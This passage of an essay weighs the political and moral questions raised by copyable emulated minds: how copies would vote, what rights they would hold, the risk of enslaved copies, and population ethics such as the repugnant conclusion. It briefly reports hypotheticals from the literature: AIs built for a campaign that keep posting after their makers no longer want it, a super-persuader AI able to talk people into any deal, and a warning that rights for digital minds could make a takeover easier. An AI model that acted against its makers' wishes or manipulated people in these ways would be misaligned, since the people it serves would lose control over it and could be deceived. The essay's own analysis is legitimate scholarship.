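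Hughes also wanted to change what selection rewards. When Hanson said that copying would favour people who work for little, Hughes replied that society could create "new selection parameters". His 30 percent rule would do this, because a clan couldn't win jobs by giving up its free time. The rule would give everyone the same amount of free time, but it wouldn't ensure that they used it in different ways.

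In his comment on the debate, Brin compared Hanson's society to the early sea, where simple creatures competed by producing huge numbers of offspring and neglecting them. He expected predators to appear in Hanson's society too, because any mind that discovered how to live off others would quickly multiply. On land, a more complicated environment eventually made it worthwhile for some animals to raise a few young with great care. Brin thought the owners of the computers might imitate this by making the emulations' world complex, changeable and a little dangerous, with calm places where something like childhood could happen. Minds that had learned to adapt while growing up would then have an advantage over mass-produced ones.

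Emulations could, however, combine careful upbringing with mass production. Suppose technology allows a simulated childhood that costs 20 for twenty years of the child's upkeep and 10 for carers. Spending 30 on one worker makes little sense when a copied adult is ready at once. But if one child in a thousand founds a clan of a million copies, each earning 0.1 a year more than its upkeep, the average child returns 100 in the first year. Investors might therefore pay for a few childhoods to find new people worth copying. That would keep adding originals, which Hanson thought would rarely be worth the expense, but nearly all minds would still be copied adults. Brin's version would work only if a successful child lost its value when copied, perhaps because the environment had changed again.

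### Why a limit on numbers isn't enough

Limiting the total number of copies doesn't ensure any of these kinds of variety. If the government auctions licences for 99 copies per human, a clan that does 10 percent more work per copy can outbid all the others, and the effective number of originals falls to one. If the government instead capped each clan at 1 percent of the population and set no limit on the total, there could be a hundred times as many people and the effective number would still be at least 100.

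A population limit reduces the pressure to live cheaply by raising wages. A copy that spends 0.1 a year on music lessons has to do 10 percent more work than its rivals to make up for it when the wage is 1, but only 1 percent more when the wage is 10. The limit would make it easier for people with expensive tastes to survive, but not for people who are slightly worse at the job.

A population limit could also leave small groups with too few members to support their own language, schools and debates. If the original population of 1 stands for eight billion humans, the population reaches 80 trillion minds without a limit. A clan with a millionth of them would have 80 million members, about as many people as Germany, which is enough to support all three. With a limit of 100, or 800 billion minds, a clan with the same share would have 800,000 members.

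How the government distributes the licences therefore matters more for variety than how many it issues. If each human had an allowance of 99 copies and could not sell it, the copies would have 800 million originals even if only one human in ten used the allowance. Employers would still prefer the most compliant of the 800 million, but they could hire no more than 99 copies of any one person.

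## Dividing political power among copies and humans

Election winners decide who gets the licences and who pays the taxes, and if each copy has a vote, anyone who can make copies can add voters. In the illustrative model, a copy costs 1 a year to run, or less than 0.003 a day. Someone who spent a year's original wage of 100 on rented hardware could run about 36,500 copies of themselves on election day, have them vote, and end them that evening. A clan that planned ahead wouldn't need the 100, because copies with jobs pay for their own upkeep.

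Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Limiting the total number of copies would not be enough, because a clan that won every licence to make copies would also hold every copy's vote.

### Voters who can divide and merge

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a "fission-fusion monster", which is one person on Monday, a thousand duplicates on Tuesday, and one person again on Wednesday, with the memories of all thousand. If every duplicate has a vote, the monster can gain votes by dividing before an election. If the duplicates share one vote, those who want to keep living separately have almost no say unless they merge again, which might be much like dying for them.

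Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, raise the same problem for AI systems that might one day count as persons. They point out that "one person, one vote" assumes officials can tell people apart and count them, and they doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains.

More broadly, Hughes told Hanson that liberal democracy depends on a shared myth of the "discrete, continuous, autonomous individual", and that technology which erodes this myth also undermines democracy and the market. He called this the "political Singularity" and found the prospect very troubling.

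Each of his three adjectives matters. An electoral roll can only list discrete people. Term limits, debts and prison sentences only work if people continue over time. A president who had served the maximum term could hand the office to a copy saved before the first inauguration, who had never served. A ballot should also record an independent decision, but if a man decides how to vote and then copies himself a million times, the million ballots record only one decision.

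Agreement alone is a poor reason to take away anybody's vote, since families often vote alike and nobody discounts their ballots. The million ballots are a problem because one person chose to create the agreement. After fifty years of separate lives, the copies would have a much better claim to a vote each.

### What each voting rule rewards

The table compares six rules. The second column describes a city of emulations with 1,000 clans, one of which has 60 percent of the copies. The third column describes a world of 80 trillion minds, of whom eight billion are humans and the rest are copies from 1,000 clans. Every copy runs at human speed and has completed any waiting period.

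| Voting rule | Largest clan's share of votes in the city | Humans' share of votes in the world | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 60% | 0.01% | Running many copies |
| Votes weighted by speed | 60% | 0.01% | Buying hardware |
| One vote per clan | 0.1% | over 99.9999% | Founding new clans |
| One vote divided among descendants | 0.1% | over 99.9999% | Not copying oneself |
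| A vote after a waiting period | 60% | 0.01% | Copying early |
| Two chambers | 60% and 0.1% | 0.01% and over 99.9999% | Blocking new laws |

If each copy has a vote, the largest clan wins every election alone. It can also create more voters without buying more hardware, by running more copies more slowly. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that one vote per emulation "works badly" and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, though it requires intrusive monitoring. A copy running at a hundredth of human speed would then have a hundredth of a vote, so a clan would gain no voting power by running more copies more slowly. But speed costs money, and a commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a call for suggestions about democracy among emulations from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that weighting votes by speed comes close to giving rich people more power.

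Another commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed that everyone keep the one vote they have today and split it with any copy they make, "electronic or flesh". Copying would never change the total number of votes, so nobody could use it to win an election. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would probably require people to share their voting power with their duplicates.

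A divided vote gives a clan the same total as a single clan vote, but it treats dissenters better. If 51 percent of a clan supports a law, a single clan vote goes entirely in favour, while a divided vote also counts the 49 percent who oppose it. But if each act of copying halves a vote, an original who makes ten copies in turn ends up with less than a thousandth of a vote, while the first copy still has half. Equal shares for all living descendants would be fairer, but each copy would then gain power whenever another was deleted. The proposal's "flesh" clause would also make human parents give up part of their vote for each child.

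A waiting period before new copies can vote would imitate what democracies do with children, who may share their parents' values but can't vote for about 18 years. Copies would have time to diverge, and nobody could multiply just before an election and merge just after it. But another commenter objected that people could design copies not to diverge, and that competition might favour doing so.

Lawmakers would also have to choose how to measure the wait before a copy can vote. If they use calendar time and the population doubles every month, a one-year wait leaves only about one copy in 4,000 old enough to vote. If they use the time a copy experiences, a copy running at a thousand times human speed completes an 18-year wait in less than a week.

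### One chamber for personalities and one for bodies

Hughes raised the possibility of a legislature with two chambers, "one based on personalities and the other on bodies". He compared it to the US Congress, where every state has two senators but its number of House seats depends on its population. Brin, commenting on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, liked the idea and imagined a version with many chambers.

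In the city of 1,000 clans, the largest clan has 60 percent of the votes in the chamber of bodies but only one vote, or 0.1 percent, in the chamber of personalities. If a law must pass both chambers, the largest clan needs the support of 500 of the other 999 clans. The others can't pass a law without the largest clan, because together they have only 40 percent of the votes in the chamber of bodies. If the smaller clans are equal in size, any 500 of them, with about a fifth of the city's copies, can block a law.

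Two chambers would therefore protect whatever law the city started with, which would give the founders more influence than most later voters. The largest clan could veto every later limit on copying if the city began without one, while the small clans could forever keep any cap on clan size that the founders had set.

Including humans would turn Hughes's two chambers into a house for humans and a house for copies, each with a veto over the other. Each human is a separate personality, so eight billion humans would outvote 1,000 clans by eight million to one in the chamber that represents personalities. In the other chamber, copies would outvote humans by about ten thousand to one.

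Copies could easily capture the human house. If raising a new mind from infancy costs 30, as in the earlier example of a simulated childhood, copies could match the number of human personalities by raising one child per human, at a total cost of 0.15 percent of one year's output. At a thousand times human speed, the children would grow up in about a week. Editing existing copies until a court accepted them as new personalities might cost even less. The house would protect humans only if the constitution also limited how quickly new personalities could enter it.

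### Old rights for new minds

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that a government might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they had the same moral status as other minds. This would remove one motive for making them. It would also create a class of adults who can't vote because of someone else's crime. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* feared that giving every legal copy a vote could end only in a huge disenfranchised majority or in an underworld of illegal copies that the government brutally represses.

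Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, such as a reputation or the ownership of an invention. They note that a copy may resemble its fellow copies more than a person resembles their younger self, and the law already holds people responsible for their younger selves' promises and crimes. Identical copies serving as police could also enforce minority rights.

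Zack M. Davis, in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, objects that the propositions adapt human political ideas to minds those ideas may not fit. Humans resent coercion because evolution gave them needs that a master can frustrate. Whoever designs a mind also chooses what it wants, so Davis thinks a designer is more like the environment in which a species evolved than like a king who needs a Magna Carta.

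Davis imagines a Senate campaign that trains AIs to argue for its candidate online. The candidate loses, but the AIs keep posting. If they have moral status, silencing them might be worse than silencing a human, because it might feel to them like being unable to breathe. Davis argues that freedom of speech is the wrong way to think about this conflict, because the AIs are acting on a desire their makers gave them, and the makers turned out not to want the result.

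A co-author defended the list in the comments, saying that it was an outline from an abandoned book and that reasoning from first principles might be as error-prone as reasoning by analogy. This reply doesn't answer the example.

The objection is much weaker against emulations. A copy of a lawyer dislikes being ordered about as much as the lawyer does, so consent and exploitation mean roughly the same for the copy as for her. Only the rights that depend on counting people, such as the vote, don't work for her copies. Davis's point becomes stronger as editing and selection change the copies. If an employer has bred a clan to enjoy obedience, the clan's million votes for the employer's party are sincere but hard to distinguish from the posts of the campaign's AIs.

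### How clans and cities might govern themselves

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few large city-states and to trust their clans more than people now trust their families. Each clan would negotiate wages, borrow money and take part in politics as a unit. Since a badly run clan would lose work to a well-run one, he expects competition to select personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves. He had suggested in 1994 that large families of copies would find "obvious candidates" to represent them in legislatures.

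Hanson expects city politics to be less harmonious, with shifting coalitions of clans dominating it and using many resources on lobbying and changes of policy. Suppose three clans each have a third of the votes and are dividing 90 units. Two of them can agree to take 45 each, but the third can then offer one of them 50 and keep 40. The clan now left out can make a better offer in turn, so no division is stable. Hanson thinks cities would try many ways to limit such coalitions and would also need strong rules against clans favouring their own members.

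One alternative he describes is the decision market. Speculators bet on what some measure, such as the city's profits, would be with and without a policy, and the city chooses the option with the better forecast. Copying a speculator doesn't make a forecast more accurate, so this avoids the problem of manufactured voters. But somebody still has to choose the measure. A city that maximises profit might evict every resident who can't cover their upkeep, and a commenter on *Ideas wanted* observed that markets don't solve the problem of how to vote on values.

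Hanson also mentions juries of randomly chosen voters and the sale of votes and citizenship. Neither solves the counting problem. In the city with one dominant clan, a random jury of 500 would contain about 300 members of that clan, and selling votes would favour whoever had the most money.

His most original proposal is a way for rulers to reassure suspicious citizens without revealing secrets. The ruler and a citizen each send a short-lived copy into a sealed computer, where the ruler's copy explains everything. The citizen's copy sends out one bit, a yes or a no, and both copies end. If the answer is yes, the citizen learns that they would have agreed if they had known what the ruler knows. This works only if the citizen trusts the computer and the ruler's copy can't deceive or tamper with the citizen's copy.

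### Would integration keep humans safe?

Under almost any rule, humans would be a tiny minority of minds, and in the unregulated case they would own most of the capital. In 1994 Hanson addressed the danger of a revolt with an analogy. He thought short people wouldn't decide to kill all the tall people, because some of their best friends are tall and because blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under another group's government, and slaves and their masters.

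Hanson therefore recommended letting emulations live and work among humans, and having both groups lend and sell through the same institutions. He warned that it would be dangerous to treat emulations as property, or to send them into space or "the attic" to avoid shocking people. *The Age of Em* repeats the advice to mix human and emulated institutions, though Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans rather than respect.

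History gives this argument only partial support. Uganda's Asian minority owned many of the country's businesses and lived largely apart from other Ugandans, and Idi Amin expelled most of them in 1972, as Hanson's view would suggest. But German Jews were among the most integrated minorities in Europe before 1933, and their non-Jewish friends and spouses and their war medals did not save them. Integration probably makes violence less likely, but it can fail to protect a minority when a government decides to undo it.

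The comparison with height also leaves out how much the copies could gain financially. At the end of the unregulated case, seizing all the humans' capital income and dividing it among the copies would double every copy's income for a time.

Friendships between copies and humans would also be scarce, and most copies would hardly know humans at all. Even if every human had a hundred close friends among the copies, only about 1 percent of copies would have a human friend. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed, so a five-second pause in a human's conversation would last more than 80 minutes for the copy.

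Speed would also bring political upheavals much closer together. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep their historical frequency but happen on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If a society running at a thousand times human speed has one such upheaval every 200 years of its own experience, humans would see one about every ten weeks. Hanson estimates that the whole era might last only a year or two, but that would still allow five to ten upheavals.

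Howells-Whitaker and Lazar identify a deeper reason why the analogies may fail. The philosopher John Rawls thought people have reason to accept fair rules partly because they are roughly equal in power, so nobody can dominate the rest. Short and tall people are roughly equal in power, but humans and persons who can copy themselves as often as computing power allows might not be.

The more convincing half of Hanson's argument is that property law would protect humans as it protects retirees today, because everyone relies on it. If humans held shares in the same funds as the clans, a government could take the humans' shares only by distinguishing human owners from emulated ones.

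However, a majority that can change the law doesn't need to revolt. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give a vast majority of digital minds control over transfer payments and the whole system of property. If copies were fully integrated and each had a vote, humans could therefore lose their wealth after the next election, but copies integrated without votes would resemble the segregated classes that Hanson expected to rebel.

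A human veto limited to personal safety and existing property seems the best compromise between these dangers. It would restrict the copies less than a veto over every law, leaving them to govern almost everything that affects them. Shulman and Bostrom defend special protection for humans by comparing them to other minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But none of those minorities owns most of the world's capital, as humans would, so a veto that protected existing property forever would be much harder to defend than one that guaranteed humans a comfortable living.

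Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons might instead live as two peoples with separate constitutions, perhaps with members of each having a right to opt into the other's. This would avoid counting both groups in one election, but it would also create the separate neighbouring nations that Hanson considered most likely to fight.

### Enslaved copies

Humans could also oppress copies. In his comment on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, Prisco asks readers to imagine waking after a brain scan as a slave in a data-processing farm, chained to a virtual chair that glows white hot whenever they slow down, while millions of their copies may be suffering the same way. He argues that people have practised slavery whenever they could profit from it without consequences, that it still exists despite laws against it, and that a few people would torture copies for fun.

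Hanson suggested in 1994 that emulations might guard against mind thieves by living in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

In the model, this is true only at the end of the unregulated case, when the wage is 1.1 and a slave who costs 1 to run earns the owner 0.1 a year. When the first copies appear, the wage is still close to 100 and the same slave earns the owner about 99 a year. The temptation to enslave copies is therefore greatest at the start, when the law has had the least time to adapt. Limits on copying preserve that temptation, since under a wage floor of 10 each hidden slave earns the owner 9 a year. Low profits also do not deter the sadists Prisco worries about.

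Slavery would also corrupt elections. If a chamber of bodies counted enslaved copies, the owners would get the seats allotted for those copies, much as the US Constitution once gave slaveholding states extra seats by counting three fifths of their slaves.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for giving digital people rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans. It also considers a right to leave some conditions permanently, so that nobody could respond to a copy's objection by reloading an earlier version of it. These protections don't depend on how many votes a copy has, which makes them easier to grant early. But the paper warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

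A commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed a harsher deterrent: anyone who makes an illegal copy would forfeit their property and legal rights to that copy. This would work badly against people who copy themselves, since they may not care which version keeps the property, and a hundred copies would each receive only a hundredth of it. It would work better against a thief who copies somebody else, because every victim would have a strong reason to escape and claim the thief's property.

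## Choosing the standard for calling one future better

Copies could have votes, secure property and no fear of slavery, and still be poor and extremely numerous. Whether such a future is better than one with fewer, richer minds depends on how one compares lives, and the main standards give different answers even when applied to the same facts.

Three futures from the model illustrate the disagreement. Future A is unregulated and has 10,000 minds with an income of 1 each. Future B has a wage floor of 10, which leaves 100 minds with 10 each. In Future C, copying is banned, and one mind has an income of 100. As before, the figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and at first they leave out income from capital.

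Suppose a mind's well-being is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its income to the neutral income, at which life is neither good nor bad for that mind. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount, about 0.69, so an extra 1 a year matters far more to a copy than to a rich human. With a neutral income of 0.5, each mind's well-being is about 0.7 in A, 3.0 in B and 5.3 in C.

| Standard | A | B | C | Best |
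|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being, neutral income 0.5 | 6,931 | 300 | 5 | A |
| Total well-being, neutral income 1.5 | -4,055 | 190 | 4 | B |
| Average well-being, neutral income 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | C |
| Total above a critical level of 1, neutral income 0.5 | -3,069 | 200 | 4 | B |
| Priority to the worse off, neutral income 0.5 | 8,326 | 173 | 2 | A |
| Income of an existing human with average capital | 10,001 | 1,010 | 200 | A |
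| Income of an existing human with no capital | 1 | 10 | 100 | C |
| Output left after the copies' upkeep | 10,001 | 1,901 | 200 | A |

The total view adds up everyone's well-being. On this view, A is the best future by a huge margin if the neutral income is 0.5, but if it is 1.5, the copies' lives are slightly bad for them and A becomes by far the worst. The best future switches from A to B at a neutral income of about 0.98. For anyone who holds the total view, the choice between A and B therefore depends almost entirely on whether life on an income of 1 is a little better or a little worse than no life at all.

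The average view divides the total by the number of minds and ranks C highest. This case for C is weaker than it looks, because a human's food and shelter cost ten times as much as a copy's upkeep. If that makes a human's neutral income 5, the human in C is only as well off as a copy in B. Strangely, the average view can also rank adding one miserable person above adding many people with good lives. Starting from one person at 5.3, adding one person at -1 lowers the average to 2.15, while adding 99 people at 2 lowers it to 2.03.

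On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its well-being is above a set level. At a level of 1, which corresponds here to an income of about 1.36, each copy in A counts as a loss even though its life is good for it. The result depends on the level chosen, since any level below 0.67 favours A and any level above 2.97 favours C. Applying the view to copies also requires deciding what counts as one life. If the plumber's thousand daily copies are separate people, the critical level is subtracted a thousand times a day, but if they are all parts of one person, it is subtracted once.

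Giving priority to the worse off means that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less. The version in the table adds up the square roots of each mind's well-being. It favours A over B by 48 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 on the total view, because taking square roots reduces how much the large well-being of the rich minds in B and C counts, while every extra poor mind still adds something. Under a stricter rule, which judges a future only by its worst-off member, C would be best.

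### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984 he pointed out that, under this view, any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives would be worse than some much larger population whose members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

In Hanson and Hughes's published exchange, Hughes asked whether Hanson's essay, read as a recommendation, amounted to the same conclusion. Hanson replied that the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him, and agreed that emulations offer a concrete case of it. He appreciates that other people created him and thinks they deserve praise for it, so he counts creating other worthwhile lives as good too. Hughes wanted the greatest possible happiness for all beings who will exist, but saw no obligation to create any of them.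 Many people share this position, but it doesn't rank A, B and C, because the choice of policy determines who will exist.

The total view does not call for as many beings as possible when resources are limited, because each extra copy lowers everyone's wage, although Hughes also described the conclusion that way. In the model, total well-being is highest when each mind's well-being is 0.5, whatever the neutral income. With a neutral income of 1.5, the best outcome on the total view is a population of about 1,600 with an income of about 2.5 each. With a neutral income of 0.5, the ideal income would be 0.82, which is less than a copy costs to run, so the best feasible outcome is the largest population that can cover its running costs. A well-being of 0.5 is more than barely above zero, though it is only a tenth of what the human in C has.

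Specialists no longer treat the repugnant conclusion as a decisive objection to a theory that implies it. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They also agreed that ethics can make sense even though many plausible principles imply the conclusion, and that a theory's other properties may prove decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view.

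The signatories reached this agreement for different reasons. Some distrust the feeling of repugnance, because people can't picture very large numbers, are bad at adding up many small benefits, and tend to imagine themselves as members of the populations they compare. People may also imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others accept the conclusion because the alternatives seem worse. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) explain in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that, according to formal proofs, every possible theory of this kind has at least one implication that seems wrong. Still others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. Parfit himself later called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

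Some readers objected to the form of the statement. One commented on *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021), which announced the statement, that it contained little argument and read somewhat like an appeal to authority. The economist Dean Spears, one of the signatories, replied that it takes a substantive position and that joint statements are normal in fields that advise on policy. The critics are right that 29 signatures don't make the conclusion more likely to be true. But the statement does show that many specialists are willing to accept the conclusion, so accepting it isn't enough to disqualify Hanson.

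The signatories note that the huge population in Parfit's example may never be possible, so theories that conflict over it could still have the same practical implications. This argument is weaker for emulations. Cheap copying would make populations thousands of times larger possible, and the total and average views would then support opposite choices in a decision people actually faced.

### Would a life at subsistence be worth living?

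We can't infer much about life in future A from human poverty. An income of 1 pays for a copy's hardware and the rest it needs to stay productive, and the copy never has to be hungry, cold or ill. But it may also work most of its waking hours and expect to end when its job does. We can't tell from these facts whether its neutral income is 0.5 or 1.5.

The question assumes that copies are conscious. Shulman and Bostrom rely on a principle that minds with the same functions and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that someone who believes only biological neurons produce consciousness could accept this principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. If that view is true, only the humans in A count.

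If copies are conscious, their choice to go on living is weak evidence that their lives are going well. Humans evolved a fear of death that doesn't depend much on how well life is going, and copies would inherit it. Their willingness to make more copies is better evidence, since it requires a judgement about somebody else's life as well as their own. But it is still weak if a copy would lose its job for refusing.

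Reports of happiness have a similar problem. Employers would prefer workers who say they are content, and some of those workers would say so without being content. The results would also depend on which copies were surveyed. The plumber's one surviving copy remembers a life of leisure, but the 999 who worked and ended can no longer answer. A fair survey would sample hours of experience from all the copies, including those who later end.

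A government could run a better test by picking one copy in a thousand at random, guaranteeing its upkeep for life, and letting it choose privately whether to keep working, stop working or end. In the model this would cost about 10 a year per human, or 0.05 percent of output. If most of the chosen copies went on much as before, that would be good evidence that their ordinary lives were worth living. If most stopped work but wanted to stay alive, that would show that they disliked the work, but not that their lives had been bad overall. The sample would have to include copies due to end that day.

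Suppose the copies passed the test because lenders had selected people who are happy with very little. Their contentment would be no less real for having been selected, though Hughes was troubled by this kind of selection and compared it to social Darwinism. If Carla's neutral income is 0.5 and Ann's is 1.5, then at subsistence 10,000 copies of Carla have a total well-being of 6,931, while 10,000 copies of Ann would have a total of -4,055. Ann's horror at the thought of living Carla's life isn't evidence of how Carla experiences it. But selection limits what the result proves, because Carla's happiness doesn't justify offering Ann the same terms.

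Editing a mind until it is content is harder to defend, because it overrides what an existing person wanted. Contentment also matters less on theories that count friendship, knowledge and achievement as good in themselves. On these theories, a copy that only reviewed contracts might be cheerful and still have a poor life.

Short lives create a further doubt. Shulman and Bostrom note that many digital minds could be mature adults who are only hours old but could have lived for centuries. If dying young is a serious loss to someone who could have lived long, these minds are badly off however pleasant their hours are. If death is bad in itself, replacing workers every day repeats that harm. But it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another running instance of the same one, and a clan that takes the second view would say that nobody had died.

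### Effects on people who exist anyway

Person-affecting views avoid the question of how good the copies' lives are. On the strictest version, one future is better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in both. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people".

The original humans are the only people who exist in all three futures, and their interests conflict. A human with an average share of capital does best in A, while one with no capital does best in C. If well-being is the logarithm of income and everyone who owns capital owns the same amount, total human well-being is higher in A than in C unless more than about 48 percent of humans own nothing. This calculation overstates well-being in A, because it counts an income too small to buy food as merely a low income.

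Redistribution removes the conflict. With the 1 percent tax on capital income shared equally among the original humans, each of them is better off in A than in C once the transition is over. Even a standard that ignores the value of new lives can therefore favour making 9,999 copies per human.

It would favour this even if the copies were miserable, which is a strong reason to reject the strictest version. Asymmetric views, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good, avoid the problem. On such a view, A is bad if the neutral income is 1.5, but if it is 0.5 the copies make A neither worse nor better.

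Shulman and Bostrom reject strict person-affecting views because such views imply that nobody has a reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Mathers replies that this argument confuses the claim that an action can be good only if it makes somebody better off with the claim that creating happy people is neutral. Someone could give up the first claim because of the climate example and still hold the second. Hughes needs only the second, so the example doesn't refute him.

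Economic efficiency also favours A. Economists commonly judge efficiency by whether the people who gain from a change could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. After the copies' upkeep, A leaves 10,001 per human, far more than B or C, so the owners of capital could easily compensate everyone else. Hanson wrote in his closing remarks that this kind of standard often justifies regulation or redistribution, for instance where a market fails. The simple model has no market failure, so the standard favours having no limit.

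Efficiency supports A for a reason almost opposite to Hanson's moral one. It measures what people would pay, and a copy that spends its whole income on hardware has nothing left to pay. The 10,001 goes almost entirely to the owners, and the pleasure or misery of 9,999 copies hardly affects the total. The test is also met if compensation is possible but nobody pays it. A stricter standard, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that at least one person gains and nobody loses. A meets that standard for the humans only with a transfer such as the 1 percent tax.

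### Consent and the timing of a vote

Hughes would leave much of this to democratic decision. This is attractive when philosophers disagree, because people can accept a fair procedure without accepting each other's theories. But the result would depend on when the vote took place.

If humans vote before any copying and think only of their final incomes, those with less than a hundredth of the average share of capital will choose C and the rest will choose A. Most residents of B are copies with an income of 10, which unlimited copying would cut to 1. Moving from A to B would mean ending 99 of every 100 residents of A. In either future, voters who care mainly about themselves would therefore choose to stay where they are. Their consent would make that future more legitimate, but it can't show whether A or B is better.

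Persuasion could weaken consent further. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any unaided person into almost any position or deal. Agreement would then not be enough to make a deal acceptable. They suggest recognising consent only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. An emulation might need the same protection against anyone who had stolen a copy of it to practise persuasion on.

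### Minds that gain more than humans do

Standards that count copies and humans equally can also imply that humans should disappear. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) explains how. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten "super-beneficiaries", minds that each have 100 times the human's well-being. If replacing one human with ten of these minds improves the world, each further replacement improves it again, until no humans are left.

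Hong shows that each exchange counts as an improvement under the total, average and priority views, and under critical-level views unless the critical level is extremely high. Strong person-affecting views can avoid this conclusion only by treating the populations as incomparable. Ordinary emulations pose a milder version of the problem. Ten copies can live on the resources that feed and house one human, so replacing a human with ten equally happy copies would be an improvement under the total view. Under the average view, the replacement would be neither better nor worse, because the copies are no happier than the human was.

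Hong's alternative, group prioritarianism, gives priority to groups that have less well-being in total. It first adds up the well-being of each group and then applies a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root:

value = √(total well-being of super-beneficiaries) + √(total well-being of humans)

If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the value is highest when humans receive about 0.1 percent of all resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, the best human share is 0.01 percent, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise. But this match depends on using the square root. With a logarithm, humans would get half of all resources. Hong's theory gives a reason to keep some resources for humans but very little guidance about how much.

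The theory also needs a rule about what counts as a group. If each person is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary priority to the worse off, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it no longer protects humans. Hong suggests defining groups by differences that help explain large gaps in well-being, which rules out arbitrary groups such as people with the same number of hairs. That may work for humans and engineered minds, but it is harder for emulations, because one could divide the population into humans and copies, into clans, or into families that each contain a human and that human's copies.

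Hong admits another uncomfortable result, which arises in a world with a few extremely happy royals and an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the masses have more well-being in total than the royals, the theory may imply that creating one more royal with a mediocre life is better than doubling the well-being of everyone in the masses. In future A, with its few rich humans and many poor copies, this could mean ignoring the copies because there are so many of them, which Hughes would be unlikely to accept as a defence of humanity.

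Mathers doubts that the conflict with super-beneficiaries is as severe as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. Some of their argument depends on how many digital minds there could be, but a large population isn't necessarily more efficient at producing well-being. Mathers also argues that equal treatment needn't mean equal payments. Few people think disability benefits discriminate against everyone else, and a state could likewise pay humans more than copies because humans cost more to keep alive.

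He also doubts that any mind could feel pleasures more intense than a human's, because it is hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure stronger than another's. A commenter replied that we should be able to compare identical brains, and that one could start from a digital copy of a human brain and make a series of changes that each intensify its experiences. Mathers answered that even identical brains might feel different pain in different bodies or surroundings. Still, emulations are the easiest case for such comparisons, because a fresh copy and its original have the same memories and habits of describing how they feel, unlike a human and an AI built from scratch.

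Mathers's most damaging point is about the claim that humans might be more than 90 percent as well off with 0.01 percent of all resources as with everything. He notes that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why, and the model's measure of well-being doesn't support the claim. The measure is logarithmic, so cutting a share from 100 to 0.01 percent always subtracts 9.2. That is only a tenth of human well-being if well-being started at 92, which would require an income per human of 10 to the power of 40 times the neutral income. The claim therefore holds only if well-being levels off much faster, until more wealth hardly helps. Mathers adds that Bostrom had earlier thought future technology might offer humans new and very expensive ways to live better.

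### Judging without agreement on a theory

Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid choosing one moral theory by asking how the special circumstances of advanced AI should change whatever policies people favour now. They group the resulting criteria under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

Efficiency counts against C, which gives up nearly all the available growth. On allocation, they want everyone exposed to the risks of the transition to share in the benefits, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They also want a rich future to satisfy neglected values that take few resources, which they call "epsilon-magnanimity". If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of it would give every human $40,000 a year, so whether the powerful are generous at all would matter more than how generous they are.

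The population criterion counts against A. Bostrom and colleagues think societies will have to choose between controlling the creation of minds and risking vast numbers of minds that work as hard as possible until someone terminates them. They prefer controls, especially if the most productive workers turn out not to be happy. They suggest letting the population grow no faster than the economy, which would keep average income from falling. For the process criterion, they want governments to act quickly and wisely without losing legitimacy.

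Together these criteria favour something between A and C with a guaranteed income for humans, which is much closer to what Hughes wanted than to the unregulated case. They don't determine how strict the limit should be. They are also less neutral than they look, because someone who holds the total view and is confident that subsistence lives are good would see the population criterion as a very serious mistake.

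The philosopher William MacAskill, who signed the 2021 statement, thinks mistakes of this kind could matter more than human extinction. His essay series *Better Futures* (2025) separates the chance that civilisation survives from how good the future is if it does. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay in the series written with Fin Moorhouse, gives an illustration in which the risk of extinction is 20 percent and the future achieves only a tenth of its potential value if civilisation survives. Eliminating the risk would add 2 percent of the potential value, while making the future as good as possible would add 72 percent, or 36 times as much.

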